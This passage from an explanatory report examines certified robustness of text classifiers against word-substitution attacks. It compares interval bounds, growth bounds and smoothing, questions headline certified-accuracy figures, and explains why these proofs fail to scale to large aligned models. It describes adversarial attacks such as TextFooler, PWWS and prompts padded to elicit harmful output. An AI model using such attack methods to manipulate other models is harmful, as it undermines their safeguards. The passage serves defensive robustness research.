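On IMDB, the method certified 81.16% of reviews with a convolutional network, compared with 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' method under the same conditions. With BERT, it certified 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, it certified only 24.92%, though interval bounds certified just 14.00%. With the convolutional network on IMDB, enlarging the replacement sets from 20 to 1,000 words lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 88.47% to 67.54%, while certified accuracy barely changed, from 65.58% to 65.13%.

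An attacker doesn't have to use the defender's list of synonyms. Bouri and Saoud (2025) report in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* that, under TextFooler on IMDB, BERT with SAFER has an after-attack accuracy of 9.5%, slightly below the 10.3% for BERT without a defence. This doesn't contradict the certified accuracy of 87.35%, because TextFooler chooses its substitutes differently and the certificate never covered them. A model can therefore have high certified accuracy and almost no resistance to a common word-level attack.

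### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud limit how steeply a model's output can change. They calculate a matrix *M* in which *M*_*ij* is at least as large as the slope of output *i* with respect to input number *j*, for any possible input. If a substitution changes input number *j* by δ_*j*, then

|change in output *i*| ≤ Σ_*j* *M*_*ij* |δ_*j*|.

Suppose a review has a score of 0.5, where anything above zero means positive. If a synonym swap changes three input numbers by 0.1 each and the corresponding limits in *M* are 1, 2 and 0.5, the score can fall by at most 0.35, so the review stays positive. For two such swaps, the limit on the fall is 0.70, which is too large to prove that the review stays positive. Training the model to keep the entries of *M* small makes more answers provable.

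The inequality is a guarantee, but the headline result is not. Bouri and Saoud report "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points more than interval training. Both numbers match their LSTM's results under an evolutionary attack called PSO, which left their model with 84.3% accuracy and the interval-trained one with 67.6%. The 84.3% is therefore an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy. Another attack, PWWS, reduced the same model's accuracy to 76.8%.

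Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits on how quickly the slopes themselves can change. With *T*_*ijk* as the limit on the second derivative, the bound becomes

|change in output *i*| ≤ Σ_*j* *M*_*ij* |δ_*j*| + ½ Σ_*jk* *T*_*ijk* |δ_*j*| |δ_*k*|.

This proof is weaker than the 2025 version. *M* already limits the slope everywhere, so the inequality holds without the additional term, and adding it only widens the range. Any improvement has to come from training, because penalising *T* makes the model's output smoother.

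The paper claims 90.7% certified accuracy on a collection of questions sorted by topic, 23.4 points above the 2025 method. This too is accuracy under the PSO attack, and it counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The model was right on 63.3% of ordinary texts, so it classified about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The 2025 method's 67.3% seems to be a share of all the texts tested. If so, the newer model did worse on that measure. A result on IMDB suggests the same mismatch, because the newer convolutional network scores 80.3% under the PWWS attack and 79.4% with no attack.

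### Why the proofs stop at small models

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Bouri and colleagues used an LSTM with a hidden layer of 64 units. The 2025 growth-bound experiments included BERT, but the formulas cover LSTMs, convolutional networks and a newer design called S4, not BERT's own layers, where changing one word affects the representation of every other word. BERT has about 110 million parameters, while even a small aligned chat model has several billion.

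Bounds computed layer by layer become looser with every layer, and large language models have dozens of layers. Interval bounds also worked well only after special training. When Jia and colleagues trained their convolutional network in the ordinary way, interval bounds certified 0.1% of reviews. An aligned model would need expensive retraining before these bounds could work, and the proof would then apply to the retrained model instead of the one people use.

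Smoothing is the more promising method because it needs only the model's answers. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for that reason and notes that some other certificate methods are currently hard to scale to large models. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to language models used as classifiers by masking random words and replacing them with similar ones before taking the vote.

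A vote multiplies the computation needed for every answer, though. If it used 1,000 versions of a 215-word review, for example, the model would have to read 215,000 words to certify that review, nearly as many as TextFooler needed to attack one. The model must also stay accurate when many words change at random. Ye and colleagues trained their classifiers on randomly altered texts for this purpose, but an aligned model given only an instruction has had no such training. Users would also have to rely on the vote, since the certificate doesn't cover the single reply that a chat model normally gives.

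Certificates need a fixed set of answers and a defined set of permitted changes. A review classifier can meet both requirements, at least for word substitutions. A question-answering system that writes its answers freely is harder to certify, because two differently worded answers can both be correct. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could give useful results for models that generate text. Distractor sentences are also hard to certify against, because nobody can list every sentence that leaves an answer unchanged. The certified film-review classifier had proofs only for substitutions, and it lost most of its accuracy to inserted phrases.

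An attacker seeking harmful output can word the request in any way. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes earlier work that obtained certificates for a narrower case, in which the attacker only adds text to a harmful prompt and a detector checks versions of the resulting prompt with some tokens deleted. The method's certified accuracy depends closely on how well the detector recognises the original prompts. The proof does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

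The best available figures for aligned models on the old tasks are therefore upper bounds. GPT-4o still classified about 68% of film reviews correctly under the strongest word-swap attack on it. If the altered reviews that fooled it were valid, its robust accuracy under those substitutions was at most about 68%. It could be much lower, since no certificate rules that out.
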